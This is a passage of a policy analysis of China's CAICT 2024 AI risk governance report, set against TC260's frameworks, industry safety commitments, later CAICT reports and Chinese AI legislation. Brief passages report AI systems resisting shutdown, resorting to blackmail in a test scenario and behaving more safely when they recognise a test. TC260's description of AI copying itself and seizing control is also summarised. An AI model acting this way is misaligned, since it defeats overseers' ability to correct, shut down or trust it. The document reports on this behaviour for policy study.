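Several of CAICT's closing recommendations would help with these problems. CAICT asks the government for a risk-grading standard that accounts for both technical complexity and the setting in which a company uses AI. The standard would divide inherent and derivative risks into finer classes and set rules for them. This could provide the missing scale and limit companies' freedom to choose their own risk tolerance, but CAICT proposes no grades or numbers.

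CAICT also wants a national risk database that combines data from across industry, supports real-time monitoring and gives early warnings. Records from hundreds of chatbots would give the retailer a much better basis for its 2% estimate, but they would help little with events that have never happened. How complete the records were would depend largely on whether companies had to report incidents, which CAICT does not specify.

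A platform for cross-border monitoring and information sharing would extend this work to other countries. CAICT presents the platform as part of a larger diplomatic role for China. In that role, China would promote its governance proposals through the United Nations, the G20 and BRICS, and speak for emerging economies at AI safety summits.

CAICT asks industry bodies to develop common standards and operating guides, bring engineers together with policymakers, and promote a "dynamic sliding scale" (动态滑尺) for understanding and assessing AI risk. The term appears once in the text, without a definition, and is not in the captions to the report's four diagrams. The context suggests a way of revising judgements as technology and society change, much as companies are supposed to review their priorities. Such a scale would need some fixed limits, such as a level of harm that no company may accept,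 because companies could otherwise adjust it to suit their products.

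## Its place in Chinese policy and its reception in English

China's leaders had already made AI safety a matter of national policy when CAICT published its report in December 2024. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. According to CAICT, the initiative calls for a system to test and assess AI by level of risk, with different rules for different types and grades of AI.

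At its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting held roughly once every five years to set domestic goals, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", in the official English wording given in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The Committee treated AI safety as a matter of national and public security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Early in 2025, Concordia AI noted that the specific steps remained unclear.

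TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) followed in September. The committee wrote it to implement Xi's Initiative and recommended grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. TC260 had therefore already proposed grading when CAICT's report asked for a risk-grading standard three months later. The report's more distinctive contribution was a procedure for companies to follow.

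### How TC260 and CAICT sort risks

TC260 and CAICT both divide AI risks into inherent risks and harms from use. They sort inherent risks in almost the same way, but CAICT sorts harms from use by who suffers them, while TC260 sorts them by where they occur: in cyberspace, in the real world, in people's thinking, or in ethics and the social order.

| Example | CAICT's category | TC260's category |
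|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Inherent: data | Inherent: data |
| Software backdoors | Inherent: software and infrastructure | Inherent: AI systems |
| Confidential data that staff type into a chatbot | Derivative: individuals and organisations | Application: cyberspace |
| Effects on jobs | Derivative: society and the state | Application: ethics |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Derivative: humanity | Application: real world |
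| Energy use of training | Derivative: humanity | Not listed |
| AI that escapes human control | No category of its own | Application: ethics |

CAICT's scheme suits a company that has to estimate losses, because it shows whose losses to count. TC260's scheme is more useful for choosing countermeasures, because the committee matches each group of risks with technical measures. For example, the committee tells developers to reduce the weapons risk by keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and tracing how customers use their systems.

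TC260 was also more explicit about loss of control, describing AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. But its inherent risks include foreign export restrictions that cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, even though such restrictions are hardly a fault in an AI system.

TC260 published first, so CAICT's report cannot have shaped TC260's framework. CAICT could have borrowed the shared division from TC260, but a common vocabulary among the same circle of specialists would explain the resemblance equally well. CAICT's own researchers had used the term "inherent safety" in 2020, and CAICT experts had sat on TC260's working groups.

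### What companies promised

CAICT also drafted a set of promises for companies to sign. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) came out in the same month as the report, with 17 initial signatories. Besides the large technology companies, they included the model developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to Concordia AI. Signatories promise to:

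- appoint a leader and a team responsible for safety;
- manage risks throughout development and deployment;
- have red teams test models before release;
- protect training data, users' data and infrastructure;
- tell the public about a model's limitations and risks;
- research the safety of newer applications such as agents.

Much of this matches the organisational part of CAICT's plan, but the loss estimates and cost-benefit tests have no counterpart. The closest is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Each company sets its own baseline, just as each chooses its own risk tolerance under the plan.

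By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT. By July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices, on subjects such as team structure, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency response. CAICT suggested that future testing could ensure that the disclosures were true and the measures effective, which implies that nobody had yet checked them systematically.

In July 2025, CAICT led the release of a revised version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its partners included Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The revision added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and extended the sixth to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios".

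The 2024 version of the sixth promise committed companies to looking for "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, but the 2025 version omits those words. The new text is stronger on misuse but less explicit about control. Neither version sets a threshold at which a company must stop.

These promises are weak evidence that the report influenced industry. CAICT drafted the first set while preparing the report, so the two are probably similar because they reflect the same people's ideas. Some signatories may also have had such teams and tests before they signed.

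### TC260's grading system

TC260 issued a second version of its framework in September 2025, with a system for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the grades depend on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the grading system to their own field. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

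This is close to the grading standard CAICT had requested, but TC260 had recommended grading before CAICT's report appeared. Sheehan and Singer do not mention the report in their account of the framework's origins. They trace the framework to a broad group of technical organisations, laboratories, universities and companies guided by the Cyberspace Administration.

Under CAICT's rule, a risk's priority depends on how much risk the company is willing to tolerate. TC260's three factors instead describe the system and its use, so a regulator could grade a product without knowing the company's tolerance. However, the factors do not measure the probability of harm, so a company would still need its own risk assessment.

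The second framework also covers large-scale dangers in more detail. TC260 warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about weapons, and that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. Sheehan and Singer find its answer to the open-source problem unsatisfying, since TC260 mainly recommends better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others. CAICT's plan has a similar gap on open-source models.

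TC260's frameworks are not binding, but they have led to more formal rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Nobody has documented CAICT's 2024 report leading to a regulation in a similar way.

A third version appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes an updated list of risks and revised countermeasures within the same basic structure. The announcement names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration as contributors, but not CAICT. It also refers to other institutes and companies without naming them.

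### CAICT's two later reports

CAICT published two more reports on AI safety within about two months of each other, with nearly identical titles. The first, from 24 November 2025, mainly covers the risks and how to test for them. The second covers governance and is from January 2026, although it has "2025" in its title.

In the November report, CAICT ranks risks by the severity of harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI summarised the ranking in AI Safety in China:

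- high priority for severe, likely risks that current systems already present;
- medium priority for data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe;
- medium-low priority for loss of control over artificial general intelligence, which would be very severe but seems unlikely soon;
- low priority for risks of limited scope or from applications still at the experimental stage.

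This differs from the 2024 rule, which compares severity with a company's tolerance. A ranking that counts both maturity and likelihood may also count the same fact twice, because a technology's immaturity is often why its harms seem unlikely in the near term. That would push rare catastrophes further down the list. CAICT does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because CAICT's president had previously stressed the importance of these risks.

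The November report contains test results that could inform a company's risk estimates. CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In tests, people without expertise who asked for code in plain language obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. These figures measure how often a model helps an attacker, which is only one factor in how likely an attack is to cause harm.

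The January report has the clearest link to the 2024 one. In its foreword, CAICT names the 2024 report as a basis for its account of the difficulties companies face. It then reorganises the plan into two strands, management and technology, which run through three stages:

- in development, companies filter data, train models to recognise unsafe requests and test them;
- in deployment, they secure servers, audit code and install filters;
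- in use, they control access, label AI-generated content and watch for incidents.

The 2024 cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks remains part of the management strand. Companies still choose their own risk criteria, but they now set them while building their management system rather than after estimating losses, which addresses a flaw in the earlier version.

The report also gives examples from five industries. Financial firms are exploring a scheme that grades AI by its level of autonomy, from one to four, and by how directly each use affects customers' money, the firm's own funds or the market. In coal mines, a model's instructions must pass safety rules before anyone acts on them. Schemes like these could supply some of the detail missing from the 2024 plan, because the people who design them know what can go wrong in a particular industry.

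CAICT has also started work on an industry standard for companies' ability to manage AI risks, covering organisation, processes and controls. This may be the most direct way for ideas from the 2024 plan to become requirements that customers or regulators could use. CAICT is also building a database of AI vulnerabilities, a smaller project than the national risk database it asked for in 2024.

The January report covers loss of control in much more detail than its predecessor. CAICT cites experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. It also cites a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced shutdown and resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Other research found that some models behave more safely when they appear to recognise a test. CAICT recommends using decoy tasks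 to hide a test's purpose and monitoring both a model's reasoning and its answers.

These experiments fit poorly with the November ranking, which treats loss of control as a risk from immature technology. They show some of the relevant behaviour in models that companies had already released, although they do not show that a model could escape human control outside a test.

CAICT does not appear to have published another edition by early December 2026. The last two came out in December and January, so another may still follow. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), could be mistaken for a successor because CAICT staff are among its many contributors. It is a report of the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration.

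Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group is stricter about catastrophic risks than CAICT was in 2024. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut systems down. It also wants countries to coordinate how they check whether companies have kept their safety commitments. The group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

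### Where Chinese AI legislation stands

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no single national AI law in early November 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, first announced plans for one in 2023, and in its 2026 work plan it promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan, which Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) also quotes, called for research and drafting to proceed but set no review date.

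On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), again promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. The legislature's standing committee passed several laws at a session that ended three days later, none of them on AI, according to the list in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

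At the same session, the committee ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. The agreement fits CAICT's 2024 recommendation that China play a larger part in global AI governance, but Xi's Initiative had set that direction a year before the report.

Narrower rules have progressed faster. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in mid-July 2026, according to the weekly industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). CAICT had listed emotional dependence on AI companions among the problems that industry could hardly solve alone. In August, lawmakers reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that included a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

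Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this order in the interview with Legal Daily. China Daily published excerpts in English as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Zhi argued that AI's uses differ too much between industries for one early law to be precise, and that court cases, local laws and pilots can provide experience for a later national law. Zhi also wants legislation to define the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users, which could settle who pays for a faulty model, a question CAICT's plan leaves open.

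AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, who favours legislating earlier, has proposed giving the State Council legal authority, subject to strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose extreme risks. CAICT's 2024 plan gives no outside authority such a power.

### Readers in English

The 2024 report has attracted little attention in English. CAICT's English website carries it only in Chinese, and no full translation seems to exist. TC260 issued official English translations of its first two frameworks, which probably made them easier for foreign analysts to discuss. CAICT's report also competed for attention with two other AI reports that the institute released in December 2024.

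Concordia AI mentions the risk governance report only in passing, in a review of the year. The review says that those three reports and an earlier one from September together address loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. A reader could conclude that the risk governance report examines both subjects closely, but it gives them only a few sentences.

Jeffrey Ding has paid much more attention to the later reports. For ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, he translated half of a slide presentation of the January 2026 report. He found its authors well informed about foreign research but questioned some of their examples. They cited KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that users could install in under five minutes, as evidence that open-source software makes misuse easier. Ding pointed to an outside analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive.

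In a later issue, ChinAI published a translation of the November 2025 report and corrected Ding's conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark was becoming narrower. Ding had missed the detailed tests of coding models. Ding also noted that most of CAICT's results remained anonymous.

The 2024 report does not seem to have received this kind of scrutiny in English. Its mistaken claim about o1's risk rating appears to have gone unnoticed.
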